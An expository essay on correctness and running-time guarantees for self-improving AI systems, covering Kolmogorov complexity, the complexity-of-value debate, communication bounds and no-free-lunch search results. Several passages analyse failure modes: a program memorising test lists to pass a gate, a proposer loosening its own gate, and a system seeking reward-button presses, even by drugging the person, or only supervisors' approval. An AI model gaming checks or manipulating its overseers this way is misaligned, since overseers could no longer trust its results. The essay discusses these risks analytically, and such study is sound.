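# Correctness and running-time guarantees for safe self-improving systems

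## Goals, descriptions and kinds of guarantee

A self-improving system is a computer program that proposes changes to itself, keeps some of them and continues from the changed version. Researchers have discussed the idea for decades, and in the past few years they have built working examples around large language models, which can write and edit code. The designer of such a system wants guarantees that it will reach the intended goal and that it will do so in acceptable time. How strong each guarantee can be depends on how much it takes to specify the goal and on what information the system can get while it searches.

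### The self-improvement loop

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the self-improvement loop to two parts. A proposer suggests a change, such as a code patch, a rewritten prompt or new neural-network weights, and a gate accepts or rejects it. If the gate accepts the change, the new version replaces the old one and the next round starts from it. The paper treats each version as a program in the sense of computability theory. This loses no generality, because the weights and code of any real system form one finite string of bits.

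Suppose a program sorts lists of numbers and can rewrite its own code. The goal is the set of outcomes that count as success, here every output that contains the same numbers as the input in ascending order. A checker is a procedure that determines whether a proposed solution meets the goal. For sorting, it checks the order in one pass and then compares the contents with the input. The proposer suggests new code, such as a different sorting method. The gate runs the old and new versions on the same 100 test lists, with a limit of one second per list, and accepts the new version if it sorts more of them correctly. The measured score is the number of test lists sorted correctly, for example 93 out of 100. The true score is how well the program meets the goal, here the share of all lists its users might supply that it sorts correctly.

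These two scores can differ greatly. A version that stores the 100 test lists with their sorted forms and looks up the answer has a measured score of 100 and a true score near zero. A version that sorts everything correctly but needs two seconds per list has a measured score of zero. More tests and longer time limits reduce the difference but don't eliminate it. Moser and colleagues allow the true score to be a quantity that no program can compute, since it may depend on behaviour over unlimited time, whereas the gate has to halt with a verdict. The sorting checker never errs because it inspects only one output, but the gate has to judge a program that will also be run on lists nobody has tried.

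Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a loop of this kind for a coding agent, a language model with tools for editing files and running commands. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places it in a family of systems inspired by the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. The Darwin version replaces the proof with benchmarks. Every new agent that compiles and can still edit code enters an archive, and benchmark scores influence which agents become parents of further versions. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues state that the method assumes a higher benchmark score indicates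 better coding ability and hence a better ability to self-modify.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system that raised one model's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the code around the model. The paper defines an agent's utility as its expected success over the whole distribution of tasks, which the system estimates from the tasks the agent has attempted. The two percentages are measured scores, so they may differ from the agent's true utility.

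The loop also needs a gate that the proposer cannot rewrite, or the easiest way to pass would be to loosen the gate's requirements. Zhang and colleagues did not let the agent change the archive rules or the selection of parents. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) makes this separation an explicit rule and also forbids adopting a change based on old tests alone.

### Description length

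Sorting is an easy goal to state because its checker fits in a few lines of code. Other goals may need far more code, and people disagree about whether the things we value are among them. Comparing goals in this way requires a measure of how long a description each one needs.

The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at independently in the 1960s. As Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define it, the complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts on a fixed universal computer U, that is, a computer able to simulate every other:

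K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. The difference K(x) − K(x|y) is the algorithmic mutual information of x and y, the number of bits by which knowing y shortens the description of x.

A goal is a set, often infinite, so one describes it with a program that recognises its members. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 2013, with material going back to a 1984 workshop) puts a wide range of problems in this form: given a known program M and a target output c, find an x such that M(x) = c. Solving x + sin x = 3 is one example. Finding a proof is another, where M reads a theorem and a candidate proof and outputs "Yes" if the proof is valid. The description length of a goal is then the length of the shortest program that recognises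 its members.

K differs from the everyday sense of "complexity". Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* gives the example of the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed figure generated by a very simple equation. Describing one particular swirl takes more bits than describing the whole figure, because one must also specify its location. K also measures only the program's length in bits and ignores its running time, so a goal with a short description can still take impractically long to reach.

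The definition assumes a fixed computer. A different computer would give different numbers, but the difference stays within a constant, which Grünwald and Vitányi explain with a compiler argument. If p is the shortest Java program that prints x, then a Java compiler written in LISP, followed by p, is a LISP program that prints x. So K in LISP exceeds K in Java by at most the length of the compiler, which is the same for every x. A compiler in the other direction gives the reverse bound.

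There are two qualifications. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, points out that the reference machine must be optimal, meaning that it can simulate any other machine by adding a fixed-length prefix to that machine's programs. A machine that requires every program to be written twice in a row is universal but not optimal, because it doubles all complexities. The constant can also be large. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that this matters for short strings, where the constant may be larger than the complexity being measured, so saying that a 40-bit string has complexity 31 means little without naming the machine.

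A counting argument shows that most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2^m − 1 programs of fewer than m bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than 2^m strings have a description shorter than m bits. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x. Since there are 2^n strings of n bits, setting m = n − k shows that the fraction of them with K(x) < n − k is less than 2^(−k). For example, fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, whatever the computer or compression method.

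The first million binary digits of π and the record of a million coin tosses both look like patternless runs of zeros and ones. A short program can produce the digits of π, given only the number of digits to print, which takes about 20 bits to specify for a million. For the coin tosses, there are so few programs shorter than 999,980 bits, relative to the number of possible records, that the odds are better than a million to one against any of them printing the record. In that case, a program that contains the whole record and prints it is about as short as any. These odds apply to the random tossing, though, and it is generally impossible to prove that a particular record has no short description.

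Another drawback of K is that no program can compute it. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. We could add a few lines that go through all strings in order, compute K for each and print the first one whose complexity is at least a million bits. The enlarged program would need the 10,000 bits, a little for the loop and some 40 bits to state the number one million. It would therefore be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. If the program for K were longer, the same argument would work with a larger number. Vitányi gives a stronger result: no program can compute K correctly for even an infinite subset of strings and give no output for the rest. It may still be possible to find K for individual strings.

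An algorithm can still approximate K(x) from above. It runs all programs up to roughly the length of x in parallel, one step at a time, and records the length of the shortest one that has so far printed x. This length never increases, and after some finite time it equals K(x). But some shorter programs will still be running, and any of them might yet halt with x as output. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no general method can tell which of them will halt. Grünwald and Vitányi quote Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover on this situation: "You know, but you do not know you know". An ordinary file compressor also gives an upper bound. If it shrinks a file to 3,000 bits, then K is at most 3,000 bits plus the fixed length of the decompressor, and could be far lower.

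### What a correctness promise can cover

The strongest guarantee is that every answer is correct. A textbook sorting algorithm has a proof that it sorts every list correctly, including lists nobody has tested. A search that stops only when a faultless checker approves its answer has the same guarantee for any answer it returns.

The next kind of guarantee is correctness with probability 1 − δ, where the designer picks the failure probability δ. For example, to check a claim that the product of two large matrices A and B is C, one can draw a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes far fewer operations than multiplying A and B again. The two results always agree if C is right and differ with probability at least one half if C is wrong, so twenty independent draws leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of accepting a wrong product.

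The randomness in that test comes from the algorithm's own coin tosses. In learning from examples, it comes from the data, and the usual guarantee has two parts. Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, the learner has probability at least 1 − δ of reaching an error rate of at most ε. *PAC-learning is Undecidable* (2018) contrasts this with the stricter demand that the learner always output exactly the true mapping. Even with a good sample, a PAC learner's result may remain permanently wrong on up to a fraction ε of cases.

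For a loop, it also matters whether δ refers to a single decision or to the entire run. If a gate wrongly accepts each bad proposal with probability 1%, independently, the probability that it accepts at least one of a hundred is 63%. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore requires the false-acceptance rates of all steps to have a finite sum. *SGM* (2025), which describes a statistical relative of the Gödel machine, likewise spreads one error budget over all the updates in a run.

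A much weaker guarantee is that the system will eventually be right, with no signal when that happens. It goes back to E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on language learning, in which a learner receives examples one at a time and names a hypothesis after each. The learner identifies the target "in the limit" if every hypothesis after some finite time t* is correct, as *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) states formally. The learner is not told when t* has passed, and *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) stresses that it never receives feedback on whether a guess is correct. The approximation of K from above likewise converges without any sign that it has done so. A designer with only this guarantee never knows when to start relying on the system.

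Finally, a guarantee may rule out one kind of error but not the other. Let J(p) be the true score of program p. Moser and colleagues call a gate sound if it accepts a change from p to q only when J(q) > J(p), and complete if it accepts every change for which J(q) > J(p). Either property alone is trivial to get, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A soundness proof is therefore useful only with some evidence that the gate accepts beneficial changes. It also matters which score the proof covers, because a gate that is sound for the measured score can still accept the lookup table from the sorting example.

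### What a running-time promise can cover

A fixed bound is the simplest kind of running-time guarantee. The sorting gate runs two versions on 100 lists, with a limit of one second per run, so its tests end within 200 seconds whatever the proposer submits. However, the gate gives the wrong verdict on correct programs that are too slow to finish within the limit.

A guarantee on expected time bounds the average, but a single run can take much longer. Randomised methods that never give a wrong answer typically have this kind of guarantee. Stopping such a method after twice its expected time gives a fixed time bound, but the method is then only guaranteed to finish with probability at least one half, and otherwise it outputs "don't know". Conversely, a checker can turn a quick method that is only sometimes right into one whose result is certain but whose running time is bounded only on average.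 If each independent try finds a right answer with probability q, repeating the method until the checker approves takes 1/q tries on average.

Some guarantees bound a method's running time relative to that of the best possible method. Solomonoff discusses a search procedure due to Leonid Levin that solves any problem with a checkable answer within a constant factor of the optimum time. He concedes that the constant may be quite large in general, but argues that it falls to 2 if everything known about the problem is already in the prior, the rule that gives each candidate a probability before the search begins. Such a guarantee doesn't limit the absolute running time, which could still be two centuries if the fastest method takes one.

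Some methods are certain to reach their final answer, but there is no computable bound on how long they take. For example, the record in the approximation of K(x) reaches its final value after finitely many steps. If a computable formula bounded the number of steps, a program could run the approximation for that many steps, read off the record and so compute K, which is impossible.

### A lock with a 40-bit code

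Suppose a lock has 40 two-way switches, and exactly one of their 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) settings opens it. The maker chose that setting by tossing a coin 40 times and kept no record outside the lock. The goal is the set containing only that setting. The lock is the checker, because we can test any setting by entering it and pulling the handle.

The set of all possible codes has a very short description ("every string of 40 bits"), but a single code usually does not. By the counting argument, fewer than one code in a thousand has a description shorter than 30 bits on any computer fixed before the tossing. But the conditional complexity of the code given a wiring diagram of the lock is small, because a short program can read the code off the diagram. For somebody who has no diagram and can only try settings, the difficulty of finding the code depends on what each attempt reveals.

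## Whether the goals people want have long descriptions

The lock's code takes 40 bits to write down, and a program that checks sorting takes a few lines. Nobody has written down everything people would want from a system that could act freely in the world, so people can only argue about how long that description would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks it would be very long, a view he calls the complexity of value. If he is right, a designer can't write the goal by hand and has to get it into the system some other way.

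### The complexity of value thesis

In *Complexity of value*, an Alignment Forum entry, Yudkowsky imagines programmers who must finish an AI before it can take in any more information from humans. He claims that for the AI to act acceptably, even the shortest description of its preferences (their Kolmogorov complexity) would have to be long, and that giving it a short goal instead would lead to a bad outcome.

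The orthogonality thesis is the weaker claim that a mind of any capability can have almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. It follows that a capable system won't automatically do the right thing, but a description of the right thing might still fit on a page of code that a careful designer could write. Yudkowsky treats orthogonality as a precondition of the complexity thesis and adds three propositions that would together imply it.

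Yudkowsky uses the term "intrinsic complexity" for the claim that what people value consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. He tests attempts to shorten the list, such as treating freedom as only a means to happiness, by asking what a very powerful optimiser would do. An optimiser that maximised only happiness would not need to give anyone freedom, because it could produce a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. He also imagines a designer who asks for "worthwhile happiness". The system proposes tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a perfect simulation. Each of the designer's corrections adds a fact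 that the earlier ones did not imply.

Incompressibility is the claim that every attempt to reduce facts about human values to one principle fails. Yudkowsky cites two failed attempts, Jeremy Bentham's reduction of value to pleasure and Schmidhuber's reduction of it to the compression of sensory information. He also argues that there are too few short programs for most strings to be shortened much. But that argument applies to strings picked at random, and human values came from evolution and culture. The failed reductions are therefore better evidence, though not conclusive, since something can look patternless and still have a short description, as the digits of π do. Yudkowsky accepts that settling the question requires first settling what makes something valuable.

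He uses "fragility" to mean that small errors in the description destroy most of the value. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification might achieve 0% of the possible value instead of 95%, for example because the missing bytes contained the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the result. This is the least secure of the three propositions. The example removes an indispensable ingredient, but an error that slightly overweights beauty relative to friendship might lose little value. It is unclear which kind of error is typical.

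Yudkowsky thinks factual reasoning, unlike values, has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. Evolution selected humans for finding fruit and avoiding snakes, and the same abilities later let them work out how planets move. If values have no simple core, a system that behaves well on familiar moral problems may still fail on an unfamiliar one.

If the thesis were only about K, it could be false for an uninteresting reason, because K ignores running time. A very short program might pick out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories until one produced a species like ours. Yudkowsky raises this case but excludes it because the computation would be unrealistically large and would create and discard billions of sentient races. He limits the thesis to "viable and acceptable" methods of development, claiming that no short specification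 that designers could reliably know and actually run would achieve enough of the value.

Human values may also not form a single goal that can be described. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that liberty, equality, mercy and other values have no common measure. If so, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. The question of length remains, because one can also describe a partial ranking, or a set of outcomes that are acceptable by every standard. But a system that must act has to choose between options that the partial ranking leaves unranked. *The Specification Trap* considers three ways to choose (hidden weights, arbitrary tie-breaking or asking a human every time) and finds all of them unsatisfactory.

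### Goals, outcomes and pointers

Discussions of the thesis often mix up the description length of a goal, of one outcome that meets the goal, and of a pointer to the goal. The request "find a number x with sin x = 0" takes one line. The solutions are the multiples of π, and nearly all of them have longer descriptions than the request. For example, specifying π times a randomly chosen million-digit number takes more than three million bits.

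However, at least one solution must be nearly as simple as the request. We can take a program that checks candidates and add a loop that tries every candidate in order and prints the first one that passes. The resulting program is only slightly longer than the checker. For example, the four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its known proofs are very long, but "the first valid proof in alphabetical order" is a short description of a proof. This description doesn't help in practice, because the loop could run far longer than anyone can wait.

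A goal can also be much more complex than some of its solutions. Suppose the goal is to write any string from a set that contains the string of 40 zeros, and a coin toss decides whether each other 40-bit string is included. Describing the set takes about a trillion bits, but 40 zeros are trivial to write, and a random guess succeeds about half the time. So the number of bits needed to describe a flourishing society atom by atom is no evidence for the complexity of value, because it measures the length of an outcome, and the goal could still have a short description.

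A pointer identifies a goal by reference to something else. "The setting that opens the lock on this desk" is a short phrase, and for a person at the desk it picks out the whole 40-bit code. "What these people would approve of" might do the same for human values. Yudkowsky's thesis is explicitly about "non-meta" solutions, which excludes pointers. In comments on a copy of *Complexity of value*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, his examples of "meta" solutions include coherent extrapolated volition (roughly, what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer), a system that asks about ambiguities while it learns from labelled data, and a "Do-What-I-Mean genie" that models human wants.

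### Knowing a goal and pursuing it

Matthew Barnett (2023) argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models have made such a pointer available. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as a "human value function" about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. He quotes an Arbital entry which concedes that a rule for working out human values from evidence is plausibly much shorter than the values themselves, but adds that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for such a rule had failed immediately. Barnett thinks the complexity of value shows only that an AI has to learn values, because nobody can code them by hand.

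Let V be a full description of the goal and M the weights of a trained model. Barnett's claim is then roughly that K(V|M) is small although K(V) is large. The information has not disappeared, since up to a small correction

K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V|M),

but it is already in M, and a designer who has M needs only a short addition. The formula captures his claim imperfectly. K(V|M) is small if some short program extracts V from M, even if nobody knows which program. Barnett needs a known one, and he has it in mind: ask the model and read the answer. He separates this from mere understanding, because a system that understood human values might lie about them or say nothing. What the answers give is also an approximation to V. How much that matters depends on fragility, and on how hard some other system optimises for the answers.

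Yudkowsky replies that a system can represent a goal without pursuing it. Suppose a planning program contains M, uses it to score possible actions by V, and takes the action with the highest score. Adding a minus sign would make the program take the action with the lowest score instead. V has practically the same short description given either program, but only the first pursues V. K(V|M) relates two strings, and its value doesn't depend on what any system does with them. Barnett quotes Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, making the same point: an AI could of course learn what humans value from Wikipedia, but "the hard bit is in making it care".

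Barnett agrees that writing a value function would not make an AI care about it. He objects that MIRI's researchers used to present writing the function as a hard problem in its own right, and he says this part now looks easier. The minus sign also somewhat supports his view, since the right program and the wrong one differ by a single character. If designers could connect M to the planner themselves, the remaining work would be small.

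Yudkowsky denies that they can. A value function has to reach a trained system through something physical, such as a person who presses a button when the outcome is good, and the system may learn to seek the button presses, even by drugging the person. Optimists reply that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it, so supervisors with good tools can keep control of the signal. GPT-4 provides strong evidence that V, or something near it, has a short description given M, but it doesn't settle this disagreement. Its tendency to carry out instructions as intended is also some evidence about what it pursues, but a system that merely sought its supervisors' approval would behave the same way wherever they could check.

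### Whether longer goals are harder to instil

One argument for pessimism treats training as a random draw from a prior over goals that favours short descriptions. A goal that takes n bits to describe then has a probability of about 2^(−n), which is negligible for anything as complex as human values. But even a 40-bit goal has a probability below one in a trillion. If designers had no influence over the draw, they would miss almost any goal they had chosen in advance, simple or complex, and the complexity of human values would hardly matter.

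The argument works better if designers have partial control over the goal. Suppose their choice of data and rewards fixes b bits of an n-bit goal and the prior determines the rest. The chance of getting the intended goal is then about 2^(−(n − b)). With b = 1,000, designers can get a 1,000-bit goal, but their chance of getting a 1,100-bit goal is about 2^(−100).

The best reply is that b is large in practice and n is smaller than it seems. Training routinely produces functions that nobody could write by hand, such as cat recognisers, and Yudkowsky compares hand-coding worthwhile happiness to hand-coding a cat recogniser. If the system has already learned a model M of human judgement, the relevant n is K(V|M), which may be small. The amount of data needed is a separate question. But the reply does not rule out rival goals such as "whatever the supervisors will approve", which may also have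 a short description given M. Examples on which that goal and V agree cannot distinguish them, even if V is simple.

A commenter on Arbital asks whether degrees of complexity affect policy at all. He argues that even if every human were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible, we would not be ready to commit irrevocably to one concrete specification of that wish. A reply on the same page points to limited tasks. If we could safely ask a system to paint all cars pink, without it filling galaxies with pink cars, most specification problems would disappear for anyone content with such tasks. Degrees of complexity matter for these tasks because the designer needs only the part of human values that separates normal ways of doing the task from catastrophic ones.

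### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

If a goal is too long to write by hand, people have to convey it through an exchange with the system. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how many bits that exchange needs. The model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective j is a function f_j that scores every state of its task from 0 to 1, and each task has at least D possible states. The agents start with their own priors and partial knowledge of the true state, then exchange messages and update their beliefs. They succeed when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores are within ε of each other, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

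The main result is that for some objectives and priors, any protocol needs

Ω(M N² log(1/ε))

bits, where Ω means "at least a fixed constant times". The agents in the model are fully rational, have unlimited computing power, receive every message intact and face no adversary. Nayebi argues that real agents can only find it harder and concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable.

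The bound depends on M, the number of objectives. With 100 objectives, ten agents, ε = 0.01 and a constant of one, it is about 66,000 bits, roughly the length of a 1,400-word article. It becomes impractically large only if M is enormous, for instance if every state of the world needs its own objective. The theorem takes M as given, so it is no evidence that human values are complex. It shows how many bits complex values would require if the objectives were independent.

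The factor N² also looks less secure than the factor M. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, derives the bound from a worst-case sum function with a uniform common prior, and adds up the communication needed by one pair of agents over all pairs. This assumes that a message that helps one pair doesn't help another. But if the score is the average of one private number per agent, each agent can broadcast its number once, to about log(1/ε) bits, and everyone can compute the average, so the total communication grows with N, not N².

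Nayebi proves a much larger lower bound, Ω(M N² [Dν + log(1/ε)]), where ν measures how far apart the priors are. It applies to a narrower class of protocols, in which each bit shifts the likelihoods by at most a constant factor and the agents first construct a common prior by a particular method. With ν = 0.5 and the 2^40 settings of the lock as states, the bound exceeds 10^15 bits in the example. Agreement is always possible in the model, and Nayebi gives an algorithm that reaches it within O(M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages. With δ = 0.01, the second term alone is 10^21 in the example, so the amount of communication that unrestricted protocols need could lie almost anywhere in a very wide range.

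A designer may also need less than agreement. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who hold different information and talk before one of them acts. It shows that exchanging beliefs until they agree on the best action can take arbitrarily many bits, even in games where a different, short conversation would lead to a good action. For example, a person who wants the lock open needs an assistant to enter the right code, even if the two disagree about everything else.

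## Blind search and the information it lacks

Trying codes on the 40-bit lock without a wiring diagram is a blind search, because each try shows only whether one outcome meets the goal, not how close it came. A self-improving system searches blindly if its proposer writes random code patches and its gate returns only "accept" or "reject". The running time of a blind search depends on how many outcomes succeed and which outcomes the search tries first.

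### The expected number of tries

Suppose there are N possible outcomes, n of them meet the goal, and the search tries them in random order without repeating any. The n successes split the N − n failures into n + 1 stretches, with one before the first success, one after the last and the others in between. By symmetry, each stretch contains (N − n)/(n + 1) failures on average. The search has to get through the first stretch and then make one successful try, so the expected number of tries is

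(N − n)/(n + 1) + 1 = (N + 1)/(n + 1).

For the lock, N is 2^40 and n is 1, which gives about 5.5 × 10^11 tries. At one try per second, they take about 17,400 years. A machine that makes a million tries per second needs about six days on average and never more than thirteen. But each extra switch doubles the time, and with 80 switches the same machine needs about 19 billion years on average.

A search that keeps no record of its tries will repeat some of them. Each try succeeds with probability n/N, so the search takes N/n tries on average, or 1.1 × 10^12 for the lock. Avoiding repetition therefore saves at most half the tries. Doing so takes almost no extra work here, because the search can count up through the settings in binary.

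Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the same formula for the expected time of every search that never repeats a try, whatever its order, when averaged over all possible positions of the n successes. A person who starts with all switches down has the same expected time as one who starts with all switches up, because the maker's coin tosses made every code equally likely. A searcher would need information about the code to choose a better order.

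### How description length limits chance

Let P be a random process that produces tries, and let P(x) be the probability that a single try is x. If a program can compute these probabilities, then

P(x) ≤ 2^c · 2^(K(P) − K(x)),

where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities and c is a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, count an equivalent theorem among the major achievements of the field. K here is the version of Kolmogorov complexity in which every program marks its own end, so that one can join two programs without a separator.

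The proof describes x in two parts, as *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains: first the process, then the outcome. Any probability distribution yields a code that gives likely outcomes short codewords, much as Morse code does for common letters. The codeword for x needs at most log₂(1/P(x)) + 1 bits, so an outcome with probability 1/8 needs no more than four. A program that contains P, the codeword and a fixed decoder can rebuild the code from P and look up x. The shortest program for x is at most as long as this one, so

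K(x) ≤ K(P) + log₂(1/P(x)) + c,

and rearranging gives the bound.

Each additional bit of K(x) halves the limit on the probability of x. K(P) measures everything built into the process, including any data its designer included. Each additional bit of K(P) can at most double the limit. The constant c accounts for the decoder and depends on neither x nor P. With only 40 bits, c could outweigh the other terms, so a lock with 10,000 switches is a better example.

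Suppose coin tosses produced a code with K(x) = 10,000, the search process has a 1,000-bit description, and c is 100. Each try then opens the lock with probability at most 2^(−8,900). Even 2^60 independent tries, about a billion billion, have a total chance of at most 2^(−8,840). This limit holds for any search program of 1,000 bits, however it is designed. If the switches alternate between up and down, however, a very short program prints the code, so the bound allows a high probability of success. A search that tries the outputs of short programs first will find such a code early.

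The bound is an upper limit, so a code with a short description can still be unlikely. Tossing a coin for each switch gives every code, including the alternating one, a probability of 2^(−10,000). Conversely, a process that has a patternless code written into it can output that code every time, but then K(P) is also about 10,000 bits. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) makes a related point about mappings from random inputs to outputs: simple outputs can dominate only if the mapping itself is simple, since an arbitrarily complex mapping could give any output any probability.

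The same inequality holds if the process can read a wiring diagram, with every K conditional on the diagram. Given the diagram, K(x) is small, so the bound no longer rules out early success. For a language model that proposes code patches, K(P) is large instead. With ten billion 16-bit weights, K(P) can reach 160 billion bits, so the bound allows a high probability for any program of ordinary length. It doesn't guarantee one, because the weights may contain the wrong information.

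### Long descriptions and rare successes

The bound concerns single outcomes, whereas a goal is a set of them. If T is the set of outcomes that succeed, each independent try succeeds with probability

q = sum of P(x) over all x in T,

and the search needs 1/q tries on average. The description length of T does not appear in this formula.

A random half of all 40-bit strings, picked by tossing a coin for each, takes about a trillion bits to describe. Blind search still finds a member of this set in two tries on average, and the chance of twenty failures in a row is about one in a million. Any particular string is very unlikely to be the next try, but the search is fast because about half a trillion strings succeed. The goal of opening the lock takes only about 40 bits to specify, but blind search needs 5.5 × 10^11 tries on average to reach it.

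Most goals are like the random half. If we pick a set of 40-bit strings at random from all possible sets, its share of successes typically differs from one half by less than one part in a million. Montañez (2016) notes in *The Famine of Forte* that uniform random sampling does well on most search problems for this reason, so he studies problems with few successes separately.

A goal is hard for a blind search if q is small, meaning that successes are rare under the search's own distribution. The same goal can therefore be hard for one search and easy for another. If a lock's owner has left it at the factory setting, with all switches down, someone who sets the switches by tossing coins needs about a trillion tries, while someone who tries the factory setting first needs one.

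A long description can still cause trouble for the designer. The search hits the random half easily only because it can use a checker, and that checker contains the trillion bits. For human values, the checker is still hard to build even if acceptable outcomes are common.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that, in one precise sense, no search method does well on all problems. In their setup, a problem is a function f that gives each candidate in a finite set X a score from a finite set Y. A search algorithm picks candidates one at a time, never repeats one, and may use all the scores it has seen so far. Performance can be any quantity that depends only on the scores seen, such as the best of the first hundred.

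By the theorem, any two such algorithms have the same average performance over all |Y|^|X| functions, if every function counts equally. The scores can be graded, so the result also covers algorithms that try to learn from near misses. The comparison counts only the candidates an algorithm examines, not the computing time it uses to choose them.

*Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (Häggström, 2005) gives a short proof of the no-free-lunch (NFL) theorem. Choosing a function uniformly at random is the same as choosing a score for each candidate separately, with every score equally likely. The scores seen so far are then independent of the rest, so the next score has the same distribution whichever untried candidate the algorithm picks. Häggström compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck spread face down on a table, where no order of turning over the cards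 is better than any other.

One consequence is that an algorithm that always moves towards better scores does no better on average than one that always moves towards worse scores. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) states that any algorithm loses to random search on as many functions as it wins, if we weight each win and loss by its size.

The theorem holds if every function is equally likely, but it also holds under a weaker condition. Igel and Toussaint prove that it holds exactly when any two functions that assign each score to the same number of candidates have the same probability. The lock meets this condition because each of its 2^40 possible codes corresponds to a function with a single success, and the coin tosses made all the codes equally likely. If the coin had been biased towards "up", the condition would fail, and starting with settings that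 have many switches up would find the code sooner on average.

### Few problems favour any given search

Equal averages don't rule out an algorithm that does slightly better than chance on nearly every problem and very badly on a few. Montañez limits how many problems can give an algorithm a large advantage. A problem in his framework consists of a search space of N outcomes, a goal with k of them, and a string of clues, such as training data or a table of scores. Let p = k/N be the chance that a uniform random try succeeds, and let q be the algorithm's average chance of success per try. Over all combinations of goals and clues, the proportion with q ≥ q_min is at most

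p/q_min.

The bound follows from averaging q over all possible goals. For any fixed clues, the algorithm distributes a total probability of 1 over the N outcomes. Each outcome belongs to a fraction k/N of the goals, so the average of q is exactly p. If more than a fraction p/q_min of the goals had a success chance of at least q_min, the average would exceed p.

Suppose we want a one-in-a-thousand chance per try of opening a 40-switch lock. For any given clues, a given algorithm can have that chance on at most 1,000 of the 2^40 possible codes, which is fewer than one in a billion. Montañez also measures an algorithm's advantage over blind search in bits. An algorithm gains b bits if its chance of success is 2^b times that of blind search, and it can gain at least b bits on at most a fraction 2^(−b) of problems.

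If the clues depend on the goal, success can be much more common. Montañez proves that the average chance of success per try is at most

(I + D + 1) / log₂(N/k).

I is the mutual information between the goal and the clues, or the average number of bits the clues give about the goal. D measures how far the distribution of goals departs from uniform. For the lock whose code was set by coin tosses, D is zero and the denominator is 40. Suppose the maker tosses another coin to decide whether to hand over the complete code or a blank page. This clue gives 20 bits on average, so the bound is 21/40, and the chance of success on the first try is about one half. If the maker instead always reveals exactly 20 of the switches, the clue also gives 20 bits, but a random guess at the rest has only about a one in a million chance of success. Two clues that give the same number of bits can therefore differ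 greatly in how much they help a search.

### Whether real problems resemble the average

The main objection to no-free-lunch arguments is that nobody faces a problem drawn uniformly from all possible functions. Häggström makes it in reply to William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that an intelligent agent must have designed complex organisms. Dembski treats evolution as a search through DNA sequences. There are about 10^1,800,000,000 sequences up to the length of the human genome, and Häggström agrees that blind search would never find one for a large animal. Dembski uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that evolution can do no better than blind search unless a designer matched the problem to the search.

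Häggström answers that uniform averaging makes each sequence's fitness independent of that of all similar sequences. Changing one letter of a healthy person's genome would then be as harmful as assembling a new genome at random, and at the human mutation rate we would all be dead. In reality, similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, and most single-letter changes have no detectable effect. A search that makes small changes and keeps the good ones can exploit this, because fitness gives feedback on how good a guess was, which the lock doesn't.

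Dembski falls back on arguing that a designer must have produced such clustering. Häggström replies that there is no special reason to expect natural laws to produce uniform distributions, and that clustering follows from the tendency of similar causes to have similar effects. He concedes that clustering alone doesn't guarantee that evolution can reach the highest peaks. But the theorem can't be used against evolution, because its central assumption is false in that case.

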